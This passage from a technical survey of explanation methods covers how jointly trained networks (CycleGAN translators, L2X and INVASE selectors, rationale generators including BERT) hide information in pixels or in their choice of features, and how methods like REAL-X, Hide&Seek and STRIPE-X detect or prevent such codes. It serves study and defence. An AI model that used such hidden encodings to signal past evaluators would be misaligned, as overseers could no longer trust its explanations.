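Noise makes a hidden signal harder to recover, but G still has to produce details that the map does not contain. Chu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where F could store the extra information without hiding it.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea but mainly addresses the opposite error, in which a translator adds content that isn't in the source image. Suppose many of the training maps have place names printed on them. Aerial photographs don't show place names, but the discriminator learns to associate them with real maps, so the translator adds made-up names to the maps it generates. When a map is translated into a photograph and back, the real names must be recoverable, so an ordinary CycleGAN hides them in the photograph.

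StegoGAN intercepts the names inside the network. As G processes a map, it computes a grid of features z. A small extra network M gives every feature a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have no counterpart in a photograph, and the program uses the scores to split the features:

unmatchable part = M(z) · z  matchable part = (1 − M(z)) · z

G generates the photograph using only the part of the map that can be matched in a photograph. The program adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden code, and passes the unmatchable part of the map directly to F, which uses it with the noisy photograph to reconstruct the map. During training, the program also gives F unmatchable features from real maps when F translates a photograph, so F doesn't have to generate false names to pass the discriminator. After training, F translates photographs without these features.

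On French maps, 66.1% of StegoGAN's pixels were within two brightness levels of the real map, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best other method. Wu and colleagues also tested translation between two types of brain scan. The training scans of the first type were all healthy, but 60% of the second type contained tumors. They then translated scans of healthy brains and ran a tumor detector on the results. The detector marked 1.1 pixels in 10,000 as tumor for StegoGAN, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN. This result is useful whatever one thinks about hidden codes, because false tumors in medical images are dangerous.

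The scores from M also produce a picture of what the system could not translate. In examples, this picture traces place names, highways and tumors, though nobody had labeled them. It is a rough guide, because with the standard settings it covered 81.2% of the area of the place names, but only 25.8% of what it marked was text. Splitting the features at a later layer raised the share that was text to 60.1% but lowered the coverage of place names to 60.0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "unmatchable" is partly subjective. For example, an early split also marks rivers, because their appearance in photographs varies so much.

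An open channel also needs a limit on its use, so Wu and colleagues penalize large scores. When they removed this penalty, the translated maps became much less realistic, and their FID rose from 77 to 271. They explain that the network can then send everything through the channel, so training does little to make F learn from the photograph.

### Counterfactuals for medical scans

A doctor may want to know what a healthy version of a scan would look like to a classifier. CycleGAN seems well suited to this, because it can learn to translate between healthy and diseased scans without needing both from the same patient. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, did this for a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with an accuracy of 91.7%. One network, P, adds signs of pneumonia to an X-ray, and another, N, removes them. Their training objective is

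L_real + 10 · L_cycle + L_identity + L_classifier

The first two terms are CycleGAN's realism and cycle-consistency losses. L_identity penalizes changes to an image that already belongs to the target class. L_classifier brings in the explained classifier C, which returns two probabilities, the first for normal lungs and the second for pneumonia:

L_classifier = average of ‖C(P(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + average of ‖C(N(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

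Here x is a normal X-ray and y is one with pneumonia. If P edits a normal X-ray and C returns (0.3, 0.7) for the result, the loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Training updates P and N but leaves C frozen.

This design allows both failures at once. Since P and N learn together, they can develop a code. A healthy lung doesn't show where an infection used to be, so N has to hide that information if P is to restore the original X-ray. Since C is frozen and its output counts toward the loss, P and N can also learn to add artifacts that change its output.

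The edited X-rays changed the classifier's answer in 94.68% of cases, compared with 37.75% for a plain CycleGAN trained without L_classifier. Mertes and colleagues present this difference as the main advantage of their method. Some of it surely comes from stronger visible changes, since the edits clearly add or remove cloudy areas in the lungs. But adversarial patterns can also produce a high flip rate, as they did for DiME, and Mertes and colleagues do not report whether the flips persist after noise or compression, or whether they also occur with a second classifier.

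In a study with 118 participants, those who saw the edited X-rays predicted the classifier's answers much better than those who saw either of two kinds of heatmap. The task may have favored the edited images. A counterfactual always moves away from the classifier's answer, so a participant who sees the clouding disappear can infer that the answer was pneumonia. When asked what the classifier pays attention to, participants with the edited images also named clouding more often. This shows that they noticed the visible change, but the study cannot show that this change flipped the classifier's answer.

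Other systems have a similar structure. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar et al., 2023) trains two generators with a cycle-consistency loss, supervised by the classifier being explained, and shows users a heatmap of the difference between the original and edited scans. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) uses a CycleGAN to turn scans with tumors into normal ones and provides a map of the changes. The risk of a hidden code in these systems is an inference from their design and from the street-map case.

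Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, retested GANterfactual on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. GANterfactual changed the classifier's output for most brain scans, but by two simple pixel measures, every edited scan was farther from its original than almost any two scans in the dataset were from each other. The edited images were also far more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned a shortcut, turning every image into much the same counterfactual.

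If the edited scans are nearly identical, the reverse translator can restore the different originals only by using the small differences that remain in the edited scans, and those differences would be a hidden code. Training may also have failed, so that the round trip no longer worked. Kelly and colleagues used the default settings on a dataset of only 110 patients, and they measured distances between images, not the quality of the reconstructions. Their results show that these counterfactuals were poor explanations, but not whether they contained a code.

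More generally, Kelly and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another. It is hard to tell whether an edited scan reflects the classifier, the generator's idea of a normal scan, or an accident of the optimization. They make the same objection to the diffusion models that have largely replaced CycleGANs for this purpose. Their own method has no generator. Starting from a healthy scan, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, identifies the pixels that were enough for that label, and gradually moves a small area of the healthy scan toward those pixels' values until the classifier's label changes. Because there is no second network, there can be no code shared between networks. The method can still produce artifacts, and they say part of its purpose is to expose changes that flip the label without resembling disease.

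### Keeping the classifier out of the training

In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) investigated how a classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina, in ordinary photographs of the eye. The classifier detected the condition much better than one trained on experts' readings of the same photographs. They trained a CycleGAN on photographs with and without the condition and kept the classifier out of the training entirely. They cited Chu and colleagues' findings about the street maps, arguing that the translators could otherwise write class information directly into the images.

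The classifier was used only to check the result. On real photographs its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, was 0.85. If the translators swapped the two classes perfectly, this would fall to 0.15. Translating once changed many of the classifier's answers, and applying the same translation up to four times changed more. The translator toward disease added yellow deposits, which doctors already look for. It also brightened the fovea, the center of the retina, but this was too faint to notice until the translation was repeated.

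The faint change in the generated image could easily have been an adversarial pattern that flipped the classifier, so the researchers tested it on real photographs. A small network trained on the average red, green and blue in ten circles around the fovea reached an AUC of 0.763. Using only the presence or absence of the yellow deposits gave 0.741, and combining this with the color averages gave 0.822, not far below the 0.847 of the full image classifier. No translator had edited these photographs, so the color around the fovea does carry information about the disease.

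A CycleGAN trained without the classifier learns how the two groups of photographs differ, but the classifier may not use all of those differences. Narayanaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the CycleGAN and the classifier could disagree. P and N's low flip rate without L_classifier suggests that such a mismatch can be a serious problem. The two translators also learn together, so they could still share a code for the round trip.

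Some methods compromise between the two designs. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) trains CycleGANs without the classifier, then discards every image to which the classifier gives a score below 0.8 for the target class. Discarding images can favor those that happen to contain an artifact, but it gives the translators no gradient for learning to produce one. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023) instead merges the classifier with the discriminator, so that a single network both classifies real images and flags generated ones as fake. This makes the classifier more resistant to attacks, but it has to be trained alongside the generator, so the method cannot explain a classifier already in use.

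### Simplified images

A *simplifier* is a network that strips an image down to what a classifier needs. If it turns a photograph of a frog into a green blur, this suggests that color matters more than shape. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When less is more*, built one called SimpleBits. They measure the complexity of an image x in bits per value:

−log₂ p(x) / d

Here d is the number of values in the image, and p(x) is the probability that a separate image model, trained on a large collection of small photographs, assigns to the image x. Plain images are more probable under such models, so they need fewer bits.

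Minimizing the bits while keeping the classifier accurate would invite a code. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so at one bit per value it takes 3,072 bits. Naming one of ten classes takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The cheapest solution would be to replace every frog with one simple picture and every ship with another. Schirrmeister and colleagues identified this risk and designed the training to avoid it. For each batch of images, the program

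1. runs the originals through the simplifier,
2. trains the classifier f for one step on the simplified images, which gives an updated classifier f′,
3. tests f′ on the original images and adjusts the simplifier to reduce the errors.

A private symbol for "frog" would not help with step 3, because the original photographs do not contain it. The full loss is

λ · (bits needed for x_sim) + 10 · ℓ(f′(x)) + ℓ(f(x_sim)) + ℓ(f′(x_sim))

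where x is the original image, x_sim is the simplified one, and ℓ is the classification error. The last two terms make training more stable. They also reward images that are easy to classify in their simplified form, so they bring back some of the incentive for a code, though with a tenth of the weight. As a further safeguard, the program stops simplifying an image whenever the updated classifier's error on the original exceeds 0.1.

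Schirrmeister and colleagues first tried SimpleBits on images with known distractions. When a handwritten digit stood next to a picture of clothing and only the digit mattered, the simplifier removed the clothing. It also removed random noise behind digits and most of a photograph that was blended with a digit. In another test, the classifier had to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and the simplifier kept only the tips of the vertical stripes. The tips are enough for the task, but they work partly as a code, because someone who saw a simplified image without a tip would have to know the convention to conclude that the original had horizontal stripes.

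Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as the images became simpler, and it fell most on CIFAR-10. SimpleBits still kept more useful information at a given complexity than blurring, JPEG compression or a simplifier trained only to stay close to the original.

Schirrmeister and colleagues came closest to testing for leakage when they trained new classifiers from scratch on the simplified images and tested them on the originals. A classifier that had learned only signals absent from the originals would fail this test. But a classifier could also pass by using faint patterns that occur in both sets of images and that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from such patterns, even on mislabeled pictures. The penalty on bits should limit this, because fine-grained patterns take many bits to encode. The simplified images also took up less space as PNG files, which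 store every pixel exactly, so they cannot contain much hidden noise. All of this makes a large hidden signal unlikely, but nobody measured how much of the classifiers' accuracy came from what a person can see.

These simplified images explain a classifier that learns together with the simplifier. For a classifier that is already trained, Schirrmeister and colleagues shrink the weights by 5% to 20% to imitate forgetting, then search for a simple image that would restore them in the same direction as the original image would. The search does not train the classifier, so the main risk is an artifact.

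They tried this on CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier had got wrong. The simplified versions suggested causes for the errors, such as a few black dots, the top of a tree or an unusual color. In six cases they edited the original picture to remove the suspected cause, and the classifier then gave the right answer. This is a better check than inspecting the simplified image, because it tests a prediction about the original. It would be more convincing if they had also made edits of similar size elsewhere in the same pictures, since a classifier that is only just wrong may change its answer after almost any edit.

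## Feature selectors that signal the answer by their choice of features

A network that rewrites an image can hide a signal in the pixels it draws. A feature selector only shows a few of the original pixels, words or table entries and hides the rest, but its choice of what to show can also carry a signal, as in the earlier example where the position of a single pixel encodes a digit.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

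Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced a method called L2X in *Learning to Explain*. For each input, a selector network picks k features, where the user sets k. It is meant to pick the k features that have the most *mutual information* with the explained model's answer, meaning that knowing them reduces uncertainty about the answer the most. Calculating this exactly would require the answer's probabilities for every possible subset of k features, and with 100 features and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion subsets.

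L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, to handle all subsets. The predictor receives the input with every hidden feature set to zero and learns to reproduce the explained model's answer. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the selector. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods, run the explained model on thousands of altered copies of the input for each explanation.

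*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) replaces the fixed number of features, k, with a penalty on how many are selected. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being selected, so it can show three features for one patient and eight for another. A third network, the baseline, helps train the selector.

Jethani and colleagues wrote both methods as versions of one joint objective. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor to maximize the average of

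log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s)

Here x is the input and y is the answer. The selector produces s, a list with a 1 for each feature it shows and a 0 for each it hides. The function m(x, s) keeps the shown features and replaces the others with blanks, and q is the probability the predictor gives to y. The last term, R(s), grows with the number of features shown. L2X replaces this term with a limit of k shown features.

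The selector processes the whole input before it produces s, so s can depend on features that it hides. A person takes the explanation to mean that the values of the shown features are enough to give the answer. But the predictor learns how likely each answer is given both those values and the fact that the selector chose to show them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that the claim that L2X maximizes mutual information is justified only if the predictor gives the true probability of each answer given the values of the shown features alone. Training the selector and predictor jointly does not ensure this.

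### Naming a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it select only one pixel from each image. The predictor, which received only that pixel, classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

The position of one pixel among 784 can encode up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, almost three times the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on random selections so that it could not learn the code. From the same pixels, EVAL-X classified only 11.4% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing.

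They arrived at one pixel by taking, for each method, the smallest selection whose accuracy was within 5% of the full network's. Someone who wanted short explanations might well do the same, but when the accuracy comes from the co-trained predictor, this rule favors the selector that signals the answer with the fewest features.

Their first lemma, mentioned earlier, proves that joint training favors such codes. It assumes that the input fully determines the answer, that there are no more classes than features, and that every extra feature adds to the penalty. Under these conditions, the best solution shows the predictor at most one feature. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and signals each class with its own reserved feature. The predictor then gives the right answer with probability 1, so the log term is 0, its highest possible value, and a second feature would only add to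 the penalty. If R counts features, selecting twenty pixels whose values identify a 4 adds a penalty of 20λ, while the code adds only λ.

Another lemma extends this to uncertain answers. A selector that shows at most two of the 784 pixels can make 307,721 different selections. There are only 92,378 ways to divide 100% among ten digits in steps of 10%, so each of these forecasts, such as "70% a 4 and 30% a 9", could have its own selection.

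The lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization with so many features. They also built BASE-X for comparison, which imitates their own method except that it trains jointly. It signaled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting only a few pixels or none.

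### Leaving out the feature that decides what matters

A selection can also mislead when every feature in it is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Doctors measure troponin in the blood to detect heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, images of the heart help show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

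Troponin matters for every patient here, but a selector can omit it. If the selector shows either heart images or a chest X-ray depending on the troponin result, the predictor can infer that result from the kind of scan. A doctor who sees only the scan in the explanation might conclude that the model ignores troponin.

Jethani and colleagues call troponin a *control flow feature*, meaning that its only role is to determine which other features matter. Their second lemma is that omitting such features improves the joint objective if each branch uses a different set of features. They prove this by comparing a selector that includes the control flow features with one that omits them. The branch can be identified perfectly from either selection, so the predictions are equally good, but the second selector has a smaller penalty.

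Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven random features. The sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas sets the probability of the answer, and the formulas use different features. A correct explanation therefore always includes the eleventh feature, but L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47% and BASE-X in 25% to 35%, depending on the dataset. The lemma predicts 0%. They attribute the difference to incomplete training for INVASE and, for L2X, to a limit k on the number of selected features that sometimes left room for an extra one.

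*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the problem can arise even without branches that use different features. Suppose a café's profit depends on whether the day is warm or cold. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, so that a blank means "warm". If 60% of days are warm, this reduces the average daily penalty by 0.6λ without making the predictions worse.

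They prove that a jointly trained pair can always hide such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. In the artificial datasets, the eleventh feature is negative half the time, so a selector can hide it in half of all cases. INVASE identified it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, close to the 50% this simple code would produce. When Ellinson and colleagues added the feature back by hand wherever INVASE had missed it, the share of important features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%, so nearly all of INVASE's omissions involved this one feature.

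### REAL-X: a predictor that trains on random selections

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor without using the selector's choices. For each training example, the program tosses a coin for every feature to decide whether to keep it, and the predictor learns to maximize the average of

log q(y | m(x, r)), where each entry of r is 1 with probability 0.5

The selector still maximizes the joint objective, but its choices no longer affect the predictor's weights. The coin tosses do not depend on the input, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. With perfect training, it would give the true class probabilities for any set of shown values. A selector could still show the top left corner for every 0, but the predictor's output would depend only on that pixel being dark, not on the selector having chosen it.

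On the artificial datasets, REAL-X always included the eleventh feature. It found 94% to 98% of the important features, compared with 80% to 86% for INVASE. But on the first dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

The X-ray test used 5,600 chest images, about half showing an enlarged heart. The selectors chose among blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether the selected blocks showed enough to diagnose the condition, with 1 as the best rank. The table gives each method's accuracy with its own predictor and then with EVAL-X.

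| Method | Digits: own predictor | Digits: EVAL-X | X-rays: own predictor | X-rays: EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |

The four methods look almost equally good when judged by their own predictors' accuracy. The most useful comparison is between REAL-X and BASE-X, because they use the same kind of optimization and penalty, but BASE-X trains its predictor jointly. EVAL-X somewhat favors REAL-X, because REAL-X's predictor is also trained on random selections. The radiologists' ranking does not have this bias, and it agrees with EVAL-X's results. However, it rewards methods that show more of the image, and a network might not use the same evidence that satisfies a radiologist.

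Separate training also makes the predictor's task harder, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added feature. The coin tosses nearly always keep between 350 and 434 of 784 pixels, so the predictor is trained on almost no selections of twenty pixels, the size a short explanation needs. Its predictions for such selections may be unreliable, and the selector could exploit the errors, which would be artifacts rather than codes for the answer. Later work also found that REAL-X can fail to prevent encoding.

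### Replacing hidden features with random values

Ellinson and colleagues wanted to keep joint training, partly because it is simpler and faster. Their method, also called Hide&Seek, changes what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Instead of a fixed blank, the program supplies a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

The selector sets a number m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and a feature counts as selected if m is above 0.5. The random value is x̂. A zero is easy to recognize as a blank, but a temperature of 14°C could be real or random.

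Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if every m were exactly 0 or 1 and the program drew the random values to fit the shown ones, because the predictor could not tell an altered input from an ordinary one. Their proof treats the selection as fixed, but the selector chooses it after processing the input. Suppose half of all days are warm, temperature is unrelated to the other features, and the selector shows the temperature only on warm days. Half of the cold days then get a warm value by chance, so the predictor receives a warm value 75% of the time, and a cold value always means a cold day. Some information still leaks, but on a quarter of all days the predictor receives a warm value when the day is cold, so hiding the temperature now reduces accuracy. This probably explains why the method works better than the proof alone would justify.

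In the artificial datasets, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the eleventh feature in a median of 100% of cases. Hide&Seek still did so in more than 99.4% of cases when the features were strongly correlated, which should have made random replacements easier to spot. It took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

The results were worse with real features from 30,000 credit card customers and artificial labels generated by a rule that switched with age. Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the important features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It still did better overall than INVASE and REAL-X on these tasks. The continuous values of m leave another gap, because a feature with m = 0.4 counts as hidden even though part of its real value reaches the predictor.

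### Words as a code

Language researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a classifier whose explanations are *rationales*, short selections of words from the text. One network, the generator, selects the words, and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. The two train together, usually with penalties for selecting too many words or scattered ones. The model being explained is the pair of networks itself.

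The predictor receives only the selected words, but the generator processes the whole text, so a word that it leaves out can still determine the answer by changing which words it selects. Many researchers nonetheless regard this design as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes it as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) also calls it a guarantee.

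Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure *degeneration* in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The rationale is as short as possible and allows perfect predictions, but it doesn't explain why a text is negative or positive.

They tested the 2016 method for degeneration on reviews of the appearance of beers and found that it tended to select color words such as "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the beer's color, so the generator could use some colors to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. The accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier that received the full text, and they interpret this gap as a sign that the code did not carry over well to new reviews. The evidence is only suggestive, because a drinker may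 really dislike a washed-out yellow.

The result was clearer when the generator also received the label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. The generator then only had to pass on that label through the words it selected. On reviews that covered several aspects of a beer, with 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

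Their remedy adds a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to classify the text from the words left out. The generator has to make it do badly. If L_p is the ordinary predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's, the generator pays an extra penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

so L_c has to exceed L_p by at least the margin h. A generator that shows only a comma leaves "pretty gross" among the other words, where the complement predictor can use it.

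With this penalty, the version that received the predicted label kept an accuracy of 86.2%, and its match with human annotations recovered to 85.7%. Two people who tried to guess the sentiment of reviews from the leftover words were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the 2016 method, and more often said the words were not enough to tell.

The penalty discourages the generator from leaving evidence out but does not prevent it from using a code. A code lowers L_p, which also helps to reach the margin. For example, if h is 0.2 and the complement predictor's loss is 0.3, a perfect code brings L_p to 0 and removes the penalty, although the leftover words still contain useful evidence. In reviews of appearance alone, Yu and colleagues found that a network could classify 73.6% of the texts from the leftover words even with the penalty, compared with 85.8% without it.

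### Rationale models since 2025

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a generator can create a false correlation in data that contain none. Full stops are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but if the generator selects them only from positive reviews, they come to indicate a positive review. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, the generator selected only a full stop as the rationale for a positive review.

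In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the generator selected a random 10% of each text and was not rewarded for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts, while one trained on full texts got about 58% of the same fragments right. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. However, it did much worse on new texts, so it may have memorized the training fragments. The second predictor had also never trained on fragments. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can learn to use meaningless words, but not that the two networks had developed a shared code.

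Their remedy is to train an attacker that selects words from a negative review to make the predictor answer "positive", and words from a positive review to make it answer "negative". If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select one from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give even odds for whatever the attacker selects. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary method, but only about half the time with the remedy, which is no better than chance. An attack can also succeed without a code, since a negative review may contain some real praise.

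The remedy also produced rationales that overlapped more with human annotations than the ordinary method's did in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8 in *F1*, a score out of 100 that is higher when a rationale includes more of the annotated words and fewer others.

Stronger language models can make rationales worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT, a pretrained language model, with a GRU, a simpler network, in the 2016 design. The F1 score for reviews of a beer's aroma was 44.9 with a three-layer GRU but 32.0 with BERT. BERT classified 47.7% of the test reviews correctly from a rationale that contained at most 20% of the annotated words and consisted of at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, articles and similar words.

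Yuan and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT's many layers, which mix information from the whole text into each word's representation. The representations become so alike that the generator has trouble separating the relevant words from the rest. Their method uses BERT's earlier layers as the generator and its later layers as the predictor, removes irrelevant words along the way, and uses the full text during training to correct the predictor. It raised F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods that used pretrained models. This is good evidence that the method chooses words better, but a rationale can include every annotated word and still signal the label with one extra comma.

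## Tests for information hidden in a selection

Someone who receives a list of selected features has no codebook, so they can't look up whether the choice of features carries a signal. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in a way that people can test. Let v be the set of features an explainer shows for an input, x_v their values, and y the label, which can be the true answer or the explained model's output. The explanation *encodes* if, for some selections that actually occur,

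P(y | x_v, the explainer chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v)

In other words, a reader who already knows the values learns more about the label from knowing that the explainer selected them.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires both that the shown values leave some doubt about whether the explainer would choose them and that the choice be informative about the label. An explainer that always shows the same feature doesn't encode, because its choice is never in doubt. An explainer that picks one of two features by coin toss doesn't encode either, because the toss is unrelated to the label. If an explanation doesn't encode, readers can interpret it from the shown values alone.

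The definition covers codes that use irrelevant features, such as showing a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair color when a cold is likely. It also covers more plausible-looking codes. Given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer might convey the correct verdict by showing only "terrible", even though it describes the day, because that word usually signals a negative verdict more strongly than "not great" does.

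### An example with three bits

Puli and colleagues' main example has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

Suppose the explanation is "a = 1". A reader who knows the explainer's rule can infer that c is 1, so the label is 1 with a probability of 90%. A reader who knows only that a is 1 has to allow for both values of c. Half the time the label copies a, and half the time it copies b, which is as likely to be 0 as 1. The probability is then

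0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The difference between 90% and 70% comes entirely from the choice. c plays the same role as troponin in the chest pain example. If a is 0 and b is 1, changing c switches the explanation from "a = 0" to "b = 1", and a person who sees only the explanations can't tell why.

### ROAR and FRESH

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation by removing the features it ranks as most important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replace the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an average color, train a new classifier from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy gives the explanation a better score.

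Retraining is meant to deal with out-of-distribution inputs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with gray, an existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar gray pixels, not lost information.

In the three-bit example, the code gets a perfect ROAR score. When c is 1, the program removes a and leaves b and c. The label doesn't depend on b in this case, and c alone doesn't help predict it, so a new classifier can only guess. The same happens when c is 0. The score correctly reflects that the explainer removed the one useful bit each time, but it doesn't measure whether a reader of the explanation could have known why that bit was useful.

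FRESH works with the selected words instead of the ones left over. As Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe it, one model reads the whole text and scores the importance of each word, a second step extracts the top words, and a separate classifier trains and runs on those words alone. Jain and colleagues call the extracted words a faithful explanation because the classifier had no other text, but as in the 2016 rationale method, the choice of words can still carry a signal. In the three-bit example it would learn to copy the shown bit and be right 90% of the time, as often as a classifier with all three bits. (Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a test of the words left over. The code gets full marks in that version too, for the same reason as with ROAR.)

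*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that ROAR also has a weakness in its retraining step. The retrained classifier can infer the class from the shape of the holes, which raises its accuracy and distorts the score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a variant called ROAD makes the holes hard to find by filling them with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. ROAD wouldn't help in the three-bit example, because the code's perfect score there doesn't depend on information from the holes.

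Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heatmap improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and its ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the heatmap. The scores probably improve because blurred maps select compact regions for removal. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained classifier was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed and 28% accurate after a random rectangle of the same total area was removed, though neither removal used any information about a model.

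### EVAL-X and STRIPE-X

EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on random selections, comes closer to measuring what the shown values say, because it estimates P(y | x_v) and ignores why the explainer chose v. Its score is the average of

log P(y | x_v)

over many inputs and their labels. Puli and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the units are *nats*. A perfect forecast scores 0, and guessing between two equally likely labels scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

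In the three-bit example, the label matches the shown bit 90% of the time, and EVAL-X gives that outcome a probability of 0.7. The code's score is therefore

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

An explainer that always shows c scores −0.69, because c alone doesn't predict the label. So the code beats an explanation that hides nothing.

Puli and colleagues call a test a *weak detector* if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode, and a *strong detector* if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector. An explanation reaches the highest possible score only if the shown values alone give the same probabilities as the full input, so the choice of which values to show adds no information. In the three-bit example, showing c together with the bit it points to achieves this, with a score of −0.33. But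 an explainer that may show only one bit can't reach that score, and the encoding explanation is then among the highest-scoring ones available to it. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector. ROAR and FRESH are neither weak nor strong detectors.

STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own test, subtracts a penalty for hidden information:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (hidden information)

The hidden information is the average mutual information between the label and the event "the explainer chose v", given the shown values x_v. A network estimates it by learning to predict from the shown values whether the explainer would choose them, sometimes with the label as an extra input and sometimes without. If the label improves these predictions, the choice contains information about the label that the shown values don't.

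For the three bits, no network is needed. Let H(p) be the uncertainty, in nats, about an event with probability p. Someone who knows that a is 1 is uncertain about the label by H(0.7). Learning whether the explainer chose a leaves them with H(0.9) half the time and H(0.5) the other half. The hidden information is the difference:

0.611 − (0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.693) ≈ 0.10

With α = 20, the weight Puli and colleagues use, the code's STRIPE-X score is about −2.48. The table compares it with three explanations that don't encode. In the ROAR column, lower accuracy counts as better.

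| What the explainer shows | Accuracy from the remaining bits (ROAR) | EVAL-X | Hidden information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c (the code) | 50% | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| c and the bit it points to | 50% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 70% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode can never have a STRIPE-X score below the value for guessing, which is −0.69 when the two labels are equally common. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding, even without another explanation to compare it with.

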